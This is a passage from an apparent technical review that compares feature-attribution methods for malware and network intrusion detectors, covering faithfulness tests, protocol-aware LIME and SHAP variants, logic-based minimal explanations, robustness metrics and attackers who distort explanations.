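Two methods can give identical attributions and both be wrong about the change an analyst cares about. On the toy detector, SHAP and equally weighted LIME assign 0.5 to each feature, although removing only one feature changes nothing. Plain gradients and single-feature removal assign zero to each feature, although removing both features turns off the alarm.

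Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that their attributions are faithful when the methods use similar arithmetic. On Mimicus+, plain gradients and LRP have the same deletion area to three decimal places. The features are binary, and for a linear model both methods would give each present feature its weight.

To test how analysts could explain a network without access to its internals, Warnecke and colleagues trained three copies of Drebin+ on its outputs and explained the copies with LRP. The copies' top-10 feature lists overlapped by about 0.85 with one another but only about 0.7 with the original's. Because the copies shared errors, an analyst who relied on their agreement with one another would have overestimated how well their explanations matched the original's.

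Methods can also agree closely because the same few features matter throughout the data. That may explain the 91.4% agreement between LIME and SHAP in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*. If most of the high-risk sessions have the same top three features, the two methods could agree without responding to the individual session. A simple control is to compare LIME's explanation of one session with SHAP's explanation of a different one. If that agreement is also around 90%, the original figure is little evidence that the explanations are specific to each session.

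Another problem with that comparison is that it used LIME on a model that the paper describes as incompatible with its version of SHAP, so the SHAP scores presumably explain a different model. If so, the 91.4% shows that the two models favour similar features, but it doesn't test whether either method is faithful.

Disagreement is more informative, but only when both methods predict the same thing. Suppose they predict drops of $p_a$ and $p_b$ in the model's score after a particular edit, and the real drop is $t$. Then

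$$|p_a - t| + |p_b - t| \ge |p_a - p_b|$$

so at least one prediction is wrong by half the gap or more. Agreement provides no such limit on the error. The gap can also badly understate the problem. For removing $x_1$ from the toy detector, SHAP predicts a drop of 0.5 and Integrated Gradients predicts 0.67. The gap guarantees an error of only about 0.08, but the output doesn't fall at all, so the real errors are 0.5 and 0.67.

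The inequality doesn't show which method is wrong, and going with the majority of methods isn't a reliable way to find out. *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (Warnecke, 2024) adds LRP's explanation for the code excerpt in which LIME favoured `memmove` and Integrated Gradients favoured `wmemset`. LRP also favours `memmove`. This agreement is some evidence for `memmove`, since LRP works from the network's internals and LIME only queries it. But LRP had a worse average deletion score on this detector than Integrated Gradients, and `memmove` is also the answer a programmer would expect. A direct test needs only three extra runs of the detector: with `memmove` replaced, with `wmemset` replaced, and with both replaced.

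## Comparisons of methods on network intrusion detectors

Network intrusion detectors usually classify flows, each of which summarises the traffic of one connection in a row of numbers. Many of these numbers depend on one another. In 5G-NIDD, a dataset of attacks on a 5G test network, total bytes are the sum of the bytes sent in each direction, a hop count is 255 minus the time-to-live field, and two features with different names both hold total bits per second (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025, *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*). Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, found that 15 of 91 features in this dataset had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature, as did 30 of 77 in a second dataset.

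Most attribution methods change features without regard to these links, so they easily create flows that can't exist. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, sort the rules that such flows break into four kinds:

- Domain rules limit single values. A duration can't be negative, and a flow has one protocol.
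- Order rules compare values. The largest packet can't be smaller than the mean packet.
- Gate rules depend on the protocol. TCP connections carry flags that mark their start and end, and UDP traffic has no such flags.
- Derived rules fix one feature from others. The range of packet sizes is the maximum minus the minimum.

If a flow's packets average 600 bytes and LIME changes the largest packet size to 500 bytes without changing the average, the detector scores a flow that cannot exist.

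### Keeping every query within the rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues define the rule-valid set as all the inputs that pass every declared rule:

$$\mathcal{V} = \{x : r(x) = 1 \text{ for every rule } r\}$$

Two detectors could give the same output for every flow in $\mathcal{V}$, while only the second raises an alarm for UDP flows with TCP flags. Nobody could tell the detectors apart in use. LIME may still explain the same flow differently for each, because some of the altered copies it makes of that flow are UDP flows with TCP flags. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call this domain blindness.

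Their theorem gives a condition that rules it out. If an attribution method only queries inputs in $\mathcal{V}$, and two models return the same information for all such queries, then the method gives both models the same attribution. The proof follows the method's queries one by one, with the same random seed for both models:

1. The first query depends only on the explained flow and the seed, so it is the same for both models.
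2. The query is in $\mathcal{V}$, so both models return the same answer.
3. The next query depends only on the flow, the seed and the answers so far, so it is also the same. This continues until the method stops and computes its scores from identical answers.

When a method sometimes queries rule-breaking inputs (those outside $\mathcal{V}$), the probability that its explanations of the two models differ is at most $\min(\Lambda_f, \Lambda_g)$, where $\Lambda$ is the probability that a run on the given model includes at least one such query. El-Mahmoud and colleagues didn't record the queries in their experiments, so they have no estimate of $\Lambda$ for any method.

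The theorem requires the models to agree on every quantity the method uses, including gradients for gradient methods. Models with equal outputs on all valid inputs can still have different gradients. For example, if the only valid inputs have $v = 0$, the models $f(u, v) = 0$ and $g(u, v) = v$ have the same output on all of them, but their gradients are (0, 0) and (0, 1).

The theorem is sound, but it is about consistency between models, not faithfulness. A method that ignored the model and returned random scores would satisfy the theorem. A flow can also follow all the declared rules and still be unlike any real traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two stricter standards, that the flow is plausible given the data and that real packets could produce it, but test neither.

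### Protocol-aware versions of four methods

The same study adapts LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to traffic data. The adapted versions have the prefix PA, for protocol-aware.

PA-LIME draws a protocol from the training data, then draws the other discrete features from training flows with that protocol. It adds random noise to the continuous features and runs a repair routine, which puts ordered values back in order, sets TCP-only fields to zero in flows that use other protocols, and recomputes derived fields. It then queries the detector and fits a linear model in the same way as ordinary LIME.

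PA-SHAP fills in missing values with values from harmless training flows. With KernelSHAP, it also repairs each mixture before querying the detector, which can interfere with how SHAP measures a feature's effect. Suppose SHAP holds the mean packet size at 600 bytes and takes a maximum of 100 from a harmless flow. The repair has to change one of them, and if it changes the mean, SHAP no longer measures the effect of knowing the mean. The paper doesn't state which features the repair may overwrite. With TreeSHAP and SHAP's version for neural networks, PA-SHAP only changes the background data and repairs nothing.

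PA-Integrated Gradients replaces the usual all-zero baseline with a real training flow whose score is close to the alarm threshold. It moves the continuous features smoothly from the baseline to the explained flow, then switches the discrete features one group at a time and credits each group with the resulting change in output. This avoids flows that are half TCP and half UDP, but the order of switching affects the attributions. If the toy detector's features were discrete, whichever switched first would get all the credit. The path can also break gate rules. For example, if the baseline is UDP and the explained flow is TCP, any continuous counts of TCP flags rise while the protocol is still UDP.

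PA-DeepLIFT uses the same near-threshold baseline and changes nothing else.

### What the paired experiments found

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared the standard and protocol-aware versions on four public traffic datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. They tested LIME on 12 combinations of model and dataset. In six of these, standard LIME returned the same top features on every run, while the protocol-aware version, PA-LIME, had an average overlap between runs of 0.575. They conclude that LIME's repeatability depends on how it generates altered inputs.

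In the other six combinations, PA-LIME had the higher average overlap, at 0.58 compared with 0.31 for standard LIME. PA-LIME was therefore about equally repeatable in both groups, while standard LIME's overlap was perfect in one and poor in the other. Perfect overlap is odd for a method that samples at random. A fixed random seed could cause it, but the paper doesn't report the seeds.

The faithfulness test replaced the top-ranked features with their average values and measured how the size of their scores correlated with the drop in the model's output. LIME's correlation changed sign in five of the 12 combinations, going from positive to negative in four of them. For the neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it fell from 0.49 to −0.30.

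This test is not enough to conclude that PA-LIME is less faithful. The average values it uses can also break the rules, for example by setting a flow's maximum packet size below its mean packet size, and nobody checked whether they did. Standard LIME also queries rule-breaking flows, so the test may favour it, just as Han and colleagues' noise test favoured methods that add noise.

Different methods also disagreed strongly when applied to the same model. For the neural network on NSL-KDD, an older traffic dataset, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137. PA-Integrated Gradients and PA-DeepLIFT, however, had correlations above 0.9 on three datasets. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because they share a model and a rule for choosing the baseline.

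Another experiment measured how far attributions changed after an evasion attack and repair. The attack, FGSM, shifts features by a fixed amount in the direction that most increases the model's error. The table gives the cosine similarity between the attributions before and after, averaged over attack strengths, where 1 means the same direction:

| Method | Standard | Protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|
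| DeepLIFT | −0.023 | 0.452 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.212 | 0.413 |
| LIME | 0.153 | 0.132 |
| SHAP | 0.221 | 0.123 |

DeepLIFT gained the most, and its only change was the baseline. PA-LIME, which repairs every altered flow, did slightly worse than standard LIME. The gains in this experiment therefore seem to come from comparing flows with a realistic near-threshold flow, not from enforcing protocol rules. High similarity isn't always desirable, because a faithful attribution should change if the attack makes the model rely on different features.

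The result most relevant to attack diagnosis is how often the top-ranked feature was one that the attack had changed. This rate rose from 0.064 with LIME to 0.152 with PA-LIME, and the average rank of the changed features improved from 73.0 to 41.2. With standard SHAP, the rate was zero. Even with PA-LIME, the top-ranked feature was wrong about 85% of the time. The measure is also unclear, because the paper doesn't explain which changes it counted or how often a random ranking would succeed. FGSM normally changes almost every feature, so nearly any top-ranked feature would be correct if every change counted.

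These comparisons can't show which part of the protocol-aware design caused the difference in results. PA-LIME changes the sampling and the repair, and PA-Integrated Gradients changes the baseline and the path. Testing two more versions of LIME, one that repairs the usual random samples and one that uses the new sampling without repair, would separate the effects of sampling and repair. El-Mahmoud and colleagues list this kind of experiment as future work.

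### Explanations that hold by proof

A logic-based explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. For an input with values $c_1, \dots, c_d$ and output $y$, a set of features $E$ is a valid explanation if

$$x_i = c_i \text{ for all } i \in E \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) = y$$

and it is minimal if removing any feature from $E$ breaks the guarantee. The toy detector has two minimal explanations for its output at (1, 1), provided its features can't be negative: $x_1 = 1$ alone and $x_2 = 1$ alone. Together they show that either feature is enough.

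The tool VoTE-XAI finds minimal explanations for models built from decision trees by elimination. It starts with all the features and tries dropping them one at a time. After each drop, a bounding technique checks whether the output is guaranteed to stay the same whatever values the dropped features take. If it isn't, the feature is put back.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared VoTE-XAI with TreeSHAP on XGBoost detectors for three sets of 5G attacks. They explained 268 correctly detected attacks and timed the methods on a further 3,600:

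| | 5G-NIDD | MSA | PFCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dataset | 92 | 478 | 83 |
| Features with a positive SHAP score | 20–25 | 59–90 | 16–20 |
| Features in one minimal explanation | 6–15 | 27–41 | 4–6 |
| Time for SHAP | 0.032 s | 0.034 s | 0.03 s |
| Time for one minimal explanation | 0.002 s | 0.0017 s | 0.001 s |
| Time for all minimal explanations | 0.5–9 s | about 17 hours per attack class | 0.6–1.8 s |

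VoTE-XAI computes a single minimal explanation impressively fast. The length comparison is less meaningful, because it counts every positive SHAP score, however small, and an analyst would normally read only the largest. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also conclude that VoTE-XAI is more stable, but they judged SHAP by how much its scores varied in size and VoTE-XAI by how often it included each feature. A feature could rank first in every SHAP explanation and still look unstable because its score ranged from 2 to 8.

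The methods often disagreed about which features mattered. For one kind of port scan in 5G-NIDD, total bytes appeared in about 92% of VoTE-XAI's minimal explanations but had an average SHAP score near zero. All of SHAP's top features appeared in at least one VoTE-XAI explanation, but this is weak evidence of agreement because an alert can have hundreds of explanations.

These percentages relate to whether changing a single feature can clear an alert. If every minimal explanation of an alert contains a certain feature, then changing that feature alone to some other value would clear the alert. Otherwise, the remaining features would guarantee the alert, and some minimal explanation would leave the feature out. Conversely, if at least one minimal explanation leaves the feature out, no change to that feature alone can clear the alert.

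In 5G-NIDD, the flow's sequence number appeared in every minimal explanation for every type of attack except UDP scans, where it appeared in 85%. A different sequence number would therefore have made the detector, which was 99.97% accurate, miss any of the other attacks explained. SHAP also ranked this feature highest, and Subasi and colleagues found it at or near the top for decision trees, linear models and neural networks trained on the same data. The methods are probably right that these detectors rely on the sequence number. But the number is a record-keeping field that may only show when a flow occurred in the recording, so the detectors' reliance on it looks like the result of another quirk in the dataset.

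The PFCP results show the opposite case. Three timing and rate features each appeared in roughly a third of the minimal explanations, as would happen if the alert required only one of the three, no matter which. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani present these as features that SHAP overlooked. But if they are interchangeable, changing just one would leave the alert on, so a low SHAP score for each is defensible.

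### What a logical guarantee leaves open

VoTE-XAI's guarantee covers every combination of the other features' values, including impossible ones. In 5G-NIDD, it must cover a flow with a time-to-live of 60 and a hop count of 10, although a time-to-live of 60 requires a hop count of 195. An explanation may then include both features just to exclude combinations that never occur. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found the same weakness in LIME and SHAP, and a similar remedy should work here. If the proof only had to cover flows that obey the rules between features, an explanation could drop any feature it needed only to exclude impossible flows.

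SHAP weights changes by how common they are in its background data, while a single exception breaks a logical guarantee. Total bytes could therefore appear in nearly every minimal explanation and still have a SHAP score near zero if the values that change the verdict are rare. Testing realistic values for total bytes would show which result is more useful to an analyst.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that a minimal explanation is correct only with respect to the model. They nevertheless support VoTE-XAI's choices by noting that some match known signs of attack, such as the timing of a connection's opening handshake. These matches are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but they add nothing to the logical guarantee, which already establishes that the listed values are enough for the model's verdict.

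### Can Shapley values rank the wrong feature first?

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani cite critics of SHAP, including Huang and Marques-Silva, who argue in *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2024) that Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant feature a larger one. Under their definition, a feature is relevant if at least one minimal explanation contains it.

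An invented severity score for network connections shows how this happens. A connection from the company's own vulnerability scanner always scores 1. Any other connection scores 0 if the user has logged in and 4 if not. For a scanner connection with a logged-in user, the login is irrelevant because coming from the scanner guarantees a score of 1.

If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 1.5. Revealing the scanner feature first lowers the expected score to 1, and revealing the login feature next leaves it there. In the opposite order, the login lowers the expected score to 0.5 and the scanner raises it to 1. The scanner's effects of −0.5 and +0.5 average to a SHAP value of 0, while the login's effects of −1 and 0 average to −0.5. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to the login, even though the scanner settled the score and changing the login couldn't have altered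 it.

A defender of SHAP can reply that these numbers are correct but measure something different, namely how the expected score changes as information arrives, and that the scanner does move that score in both directions. The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a logged-in user who isn't the scanner, whose score is 0, the scanner gets the full +1 and the login gets 0.

These replies support the arithmetic but don't justify the common use of SHAP to rank what produced an output. An analyst who tested only the top feature would change the login and see no effect, and might never test the scanner. Minimal explanations avoid that mistake, but they don't measure how much a feature matters, and a relevant feature may matter only for inputs that never occur. The example proves that this kind of error is possible but doesn't show how often it happens with real detectors.

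### Why the winners differ

Two further studies compare attribution methods on intrusion detection. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) uses real alerts from Tallinn University of Technology and a neural network that classifies them as important or irrelevant. *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based...* (Kumar and Thing, 2024) compares SHAP with TRUSTEE, the tool that Mohammed and Zhang used to imitate malware classifiers with decision trees.

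| Study | Data | Detector | Methods | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues, standard versions | Four public traffic datasets | Neural network | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME | Correlation with output change after replacing top features with averages | 0.63, 0.57, 0.51, 0.28 |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues, protocol-aware versions | Same | Same | Same | Same | 0.62, 0.43, 0.54, −0.07 |
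| Kalakoti and colleagues | 20,000 alerts from a university network | LSTM, a type of neural network | Same | Correlation with output change after replacing random sets of features | 0.40, 0.18, 0.76, 0.42 |
| Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani | Three 5G attack datasets | XGBoost | SHAP, minimal explanations | Length, consistency, speed | Minimal explanations better on all three |
| Subasi and colleagues | 5G-NIDD and UDPLag, a set of denial-of-service attacks | Decision tree, linear model, neural network | SHAP, permutation importance, the models' own weights | Whether a new decision tree works well with only the top three features | 1 of 5 feature sets for 5G-NIDD, 4 of 11 for UDPLag |
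| Kumar and Thing | Traffic from the Mirai botnet | Kitsune, HorusEye, ENIDrift | SHAP, TRUSTEE | Share of the tree's features that SHAP also ranks highly | 0.17, 0.38, 0 |

DeepLIFT's lead over SHAP in the alert study may be largely due to their different baselines. Kalakoti and colleagues used SHAP's DeepExplainer, which applies rules based on DeepLIFT's and averages the results over a set of background examples, so the two methods do much the same calculation with different reference points. The paper doesn't report the methods' baselines or the test's replacement values, so DeepLIFT could have benefited from a baseline that matched those values. That can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients also uses a baseline and came last.

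DeepLIFT was also best on the study's measure of reliability, for which security analysts named five features that determine an alert's importance. On average, DeepLIFT's top five features included about 68% of the analysts' five. Because this measure compares attributions with analysts' judgment, it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Subasi and colleagues draw the most negative conclusion, that lists of important features have no practical value in security. Their main evidence is that the top features for UDPLag changed with the random seed, batch size and training algorithm, while standard accuracy measures changed by at most 0.1%. But each change produced a new model, and with so many correlated features, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. Faithful attributions should then differ.

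The same objection applies to their transfer test. The three features that matter most to a neural network may not be enough to train a decision tree, even if the attribution is perfect. The result is still a useful warning against treating an explanation of one detector as a description of the attack.

Kumar and Thing report that SHAP and TRUSTEE conflict for two of three detectors, with HorusEye as the exception. However, the three scores they list for Kitsune are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.37, not the reported 0.167. At 0.37, Kitsune would have about the same agreement as HorusEye, so HorusEye would not be the only exception.

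TRUSTEE's tree also failed to imitate HorusEye. Kumar and Thing measured the imitation with R-squared, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a tree no better than always predicting the average. The full tree for HorusEye scored −1.365, and the simplified version contained no decisions. Agreement between SHAP and a tree this inaccurate isn't evidence for either. Kitsune's tree scored 0.786, so of the two detectors, only Kitsune allows a meaningful comparison between SHAP and the tree.

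A direct test in the same paper is more informative about SHAP. TRUSTEE's developers had spread Mirai's attack packets out over time, which lowers the packet rate but keeps the traffic realistic, and Kitsune's anomaly scores fell to the level of harmless traffic. When Kumar and Thing repeated the test on HorusEye, its scores fell much less. SHAP's top three features for Kitsune are all packet counts, while its top two for HorusEye measure variation in packet size. Both rankings are consistent with how the detectors responded.

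## Whether an attacker can distort the explanation

A developer debugging a model can usually assume that nobody is trying to mislead the debugging. An analyst investigating an attack can't, because an attacker who expects someone to read the explanation has a reason to shape it. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on explanations and defences against them, sort attackers by what they control. In attack diagnosis, four parties matter:

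- Whoever supplies the input, which is often the suspect, since the file, email or traffic under investigation came from them.
- Whoever supplies training data, which affects the model and, through it, the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger consider it an open question how much this matters for attacks on explanations.
- Whoever supplies the model, such as a vendor, a download site or a training service.
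- Whoever runs the whole system, including the software that computes the explanations.

Researchers have altered explanations by making small changes to an input that left the model's output almost the same, and by changing the model while keeping its accuracy about the same. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews more than 50 papers on such attacks and the defences against them.

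### Measuring how far an explanation moves

A defender can measure how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues, who introduced infidelity, also defined maximum sensitivity:

$$\text{SENS}(x) = \max_{\lVert \tilde x - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(\tilde x) - \phi(x)\rVert$$

Here $\tilde x$ is an altered input, $r$ is the largest change allowed, and a low value means a stable explanation. Testers usually estimate the maximum by trying random changes, so the result is only a lower limit, and an attacker who searches deliberately may find a worse case.

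Attribution similarity instead compares the order of the features, using the top-k overlap or rank correlation between the explanations of $x$ and $\tilde x$. It can disagree with measures of the distance between scores. If the scores change from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.33, 0.33, 0.34), the distance is only 0.014, but the top feature is different and the top-1 overlap is zero. Doubling every score produces a large distance but leaves the order unchanged. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) adds that maximum sensitivity is hard to compare across methods because their scores have different ranges. If the attribution method uses sampling, the tester also has to allow for normal variation between runs.

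Neither measure tests faithfulness. As Yeh and colleagues point out, an explanation that is the same for every input has a maximum sensitivity of zero.

A stability index can also hide how much an explanation changes. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found that SHAP values for phishing and network-traffic classifiers can drift even when predictions barely change. Their stability index divides a model's drift by its drift at the largest input change tested. A model whose drift rises steadily to 0.01 therefore gets the same index as one whose drift rises steadily to 10. They acknowledge this limitation, and also that their altered inputs can break the rules linking one feature to another.

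### When an explanation ought to change

These measures count every change in an explanation as a fault, although a faithful explanation has to change when the model's behaviour does. Noppel and Wressnegger give the example of two similar images that a model labels "dog" and "cat". The explanations are for different labels, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

Requiring both inputs to have the same predicted class fixes only part of this problem. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trained a small network for which some altered inputs kept their class but had internal representations close to those of the other class. They therefore proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation or its output. For the output, the measure is

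$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{\tilde x} \frac{\bigl\lVert (\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x)) / \phi(x) \bigr\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert h(x) - h(\tilde x)\rVert,\ \epsilon\bigr)}$$

where $h$ gives the logits, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the maximum covers nearby inputs with the same predicted class. A high value means that the explanation moved a lot compared with the output. The top of the fraction uses percentage changes so that methods with different score ranges are comparable, but a percentage change is undefined for a feature that originally scored zero, as many features do in LIME's explanations.

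On three tabular datasets about credit, bail and income, SmoothGrad was the most stable method by the representation and output measures, 12.7% better than the others on average.

### Comparing inputs with similar outputs

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the older measures partly measure the model's fragility. When the researchers added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel value of an image, the network misclassified about half of the resulting images. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. If a test includes misclassified images, a bad score may reflect the network rather than the explanation method.

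Their alternative, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), averages the change in the explanation over a restricted set of inputs:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\bigl[\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x)\rVert_2\bigr], \quad \lvert F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)\rvert \le \delta, \quad \lVert \tilde x - x\rVert_2 \le \rho$$

$F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. An altered input counts only if it stays within $\rho$ of the original input and its logit stays within $\delta$ of the original logit. A low OSR is good. Kiourti and colleagues produce the altered inputs by training a separate image generator for each image they explain, which takes from 46 seconds to about three minutes.

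They tested OSR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one network properly and stopped another after one or two passes through the data:

| Dataset | Accuracy, well-trained | Accuracy, badly trained | How the older sensitivity ranking changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69% | SmoothGrad moved from second to first |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% | Integrated Gradients moved from last to fourth |
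| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% | Guided backpropagation moved from third to last |

OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on each dataset. Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that OSR measures the explanation method and not the model.

The objection to the older measures is sound, but a constant ranking is weak evidence for the new one. OSR doesn't rescale the attributions, so a method whose scores are always small will tend to have a low OSR. If each method's typical score size is similar in both networks, that alone would keep the ranking the same. Dividing each method's OSR by the average length of its attributions would test this.

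The experiments also used a loose definition of similar outputs. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high $\delta$, and their example images use 5. In a detector with a single logit, a fall from 5 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.5, so a faithful explanation should probably change too. The printed training formula for the generator is also odd, because it penalises images until their logit has fallen by at least $\delta$. This pushes their outputs away from the original instead of keeping them close.

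Even with a very small $\delta$, OSR can penalize a correct explanation, as the toy detector $\min(1,\ 2x_1 + x_2)$ shows. At (0.35, 0.35) its output is 1 and its gradient is (0, 0). At (0.33, 0.33) its output is 0.99 and its gradient is (2, 1). OSR would treat these outputs as similar and count the gradient's jump of 2.24 against the gradient method, although the gradient is correct at both points. Integrated Gradients changes by less than 0.01 between them. An analyst may well prefer the steadier explanation, but its steadiness doesn't come from greater faithfulness.

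*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) applied a stricter version of the idea to security data. Tolay altered traffic from internet-connected devices and kept a change only if the model's classification stayed the same and the predicted probability of an attack moved by at most 0.05. TreeSHAP's explanations were most stable overall for a random forest. For XGBoost, the attributions kept much the same order and signs, but the top features changed more often and the scores changed more.

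Part of the drift in XGBoost's explanations may reflect real changes in the model's output. Rajhans and Khawarev note that TreeSHAP explains XGBoost in logits and random forests in probabilities. A drop in predicted probability from 0.9999 to 0.95 is within Tolay's limit but lowers the logit from 9.2 to 2.9. If Tolay explained XGBoost in logits, its attribution scores would have to change by 6.3 in total to remain correct for such a drop.

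### Stability and fidelity

Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients was less robust and more faithful. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, had found that both can improve together. On MNIST, averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input lowered maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 (lower is better for both).

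The studies defined fidelity differently. Kiourti and colleagues used a correlation metric, for which they removed half the pixels at a time on MNIST, and Yeh and colleagues used infidelity, which is a squared error. Averaging shrinks erratic scores, which can reduce the squared error without improving the correlation.

Sarpong and Commey argue that the real tension is between fidelity at one input and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. At (0.35, 0.35), SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 gives attribution scores of about (0.8, 0.4) for the toy detector. These scores are a reasonable summary of how the detector behaves on nearby inputs, but they are wrong for very small changes at the point itself, where the gradient is zero. An investigator asking about one file should care more about fidelity at that file.

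### Different attackers call for different kinds of robustness

Noppel and Wressnegger show that the right definition of robustness depends on what the attacker wants:

| Attacker's aim | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Keep the verdict and change the explanation | An explanation that stays similar while the class stays the same |
| Change the verdict and keep the explanation | An explanation that changes visibly when the class changes |
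| Change both | A limit on how far the explanation can move, even when the class changes |

The last two requirements conflict. Requiring explanations to stay similar when the class changes helps an attacker evade a detector without the explanation showing it, while requiring a large change gives an attacker more room to replace the explanation with a misleading one. A single robustness score therefore can't show that a method is safe against attackers in general. OSR and Tolay's test cover only the first row, because they compare inputs with the same verdict.

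### Average fidelity and chosen inputs

An average fidelity score measures how well an attribution method performs on inputs drawn at random, but an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a method has an infidelity of 0.001 on 999 out of every 1,000 ordinary files and 1 on the remaining file. Its average is 0.002, which looks excellent, but an attacker needs only one file on which the method fails. Testing more ordinary files makes the average more precise but doesn't rule out such failures, and the attacker's file may be unlike any of the files tested.

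OSR is also an average, so it has the same weakness. Maximum sensitivity is meant to measure the worst case, although random sampling may not find it.

### Checks that still carry information

An analyst can measure fidelity on the suspect input itself by replacing the features named in the explanation and rerunning the model. The result doesn't depend on whether someone shaped the attribution. A team choosing an explanation method in advance can test candidates on attacked samples, including some from a tester who knows which method the team uses. That knowledge can matter a great deal, as it did for the attack detector PASA.

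El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if an attribution method never queries impossible inputs, the model's behaviour on those inputs cannot affect the explanation. This guarantee is most useful when the model came from someone else. It does not protect against an attacker who submits a valid input.

If a team saved a copy of the model before an attacker could reach it, the team can compare that file directly with the current model's, then use trusted software to explain the same input with both models. Checking accuracy is a poor substitute, because Noppel and Wressnegger's threat model includes altered models that match the original's accuracy or even nearly all of its predictions. Comparison with a newly trained model also gives weaker evidence, since two untampered models can rely on different features. If the training data was poisoned, the saved copy has the same fault, and the team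 needs a small dataset it knows is clean.

For some methods, we can prove that the explanation stays the same for all inputs within a certain distance. Many neural networks are made of linear pieces, and the plain gradient is constant within each piece. The toy detector's gradient stays at (0, 0) as long as $2x_1 + x_2$ is above 1. The distance from (1, 1) to that boundary is $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$, so no smaller change to the input can alter the explanation. But that explanation gives no credit to either feature, so the bound guarantees only that it is stable, not that it is faithful.

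Other bounds cover the list of top features. One approach averages a model's behaviour over noisy inputs and guarantees, with high probability, a minimum overlap between the top-k features before and after any input change within a fixed distance. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier certificates relied on heavily smoothed classifiers and were often too conservative to be useful. Its sampling procedure gives a probabilistic guarantee for any attribution method, and its results show that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. Wang and Jia's bound for EnsembleSHAP is closer to what an investigator wants, because it guarantees that the explanation includes a minimum number of the words the attacker changed. All these bounds assume a limit on what the attacker changes, which does not apply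 to someone who writes a malicious file from scratch.

### Whether to use attributions against an attacker

Even an attribution that the analyst doesn't trust can suggest which few features to test. If an attacker has distorted it, the tests will show little effect, and the analyst will have lost some time but won't have accepted a false cause.

Distorting the explanation also gives the attacker a second task. Noppel and Wressnegger expect attacks that account for the explanation to need changes at least as large as attacks on the prediction alone. They add that attacks aimed at one explanation method generally don't work on others, although some work on closely related methods. Baniecki and Biecek describe combining several methods as a defence. Noppel and Wressnegger also argue that explanations would become an effective tool against attacks if researchers could make them robust, because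 a robust explanation could expose a backdoor trigger.

The counterargument is that this robustness mostly doesn't exist yet. Noppel and Wressnegger found few defences designed for attacks on explanations, and many of the proofs concern plain gradients rather than the methods people use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), accepts that explanations help with research and improving models, but considers their secure and reliable use in formal assessments questionable.

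An attribution that leaves out the real cause is also more dangerous than one that names a false cause. An analyst can discover that a cause is false by testing it, but an analyst who sees ten harmless features and closes the case never tests the one that mattered. Attributions are therefore much better for suggesting causes than for showing that a file or model is safe.

On balance, the case for using feature attributions is convincing when the analyst controls the model and can rerun it on altered inputs. It is much weaker when a vendor sends a regulator explanations without giving it access to the model. The regulator can't test any of the named features, so the explanations are no better as evidence than the vendor's description of the model.

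## Studies of analysts who use explanations

An analyst who can rerun the model can catch a misleading attribution, but reruns take time. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that an average security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems, receives 3,832 alerts a day and ignores 62% of them. With this many alerts, many analysts will decide from the explanation alone.

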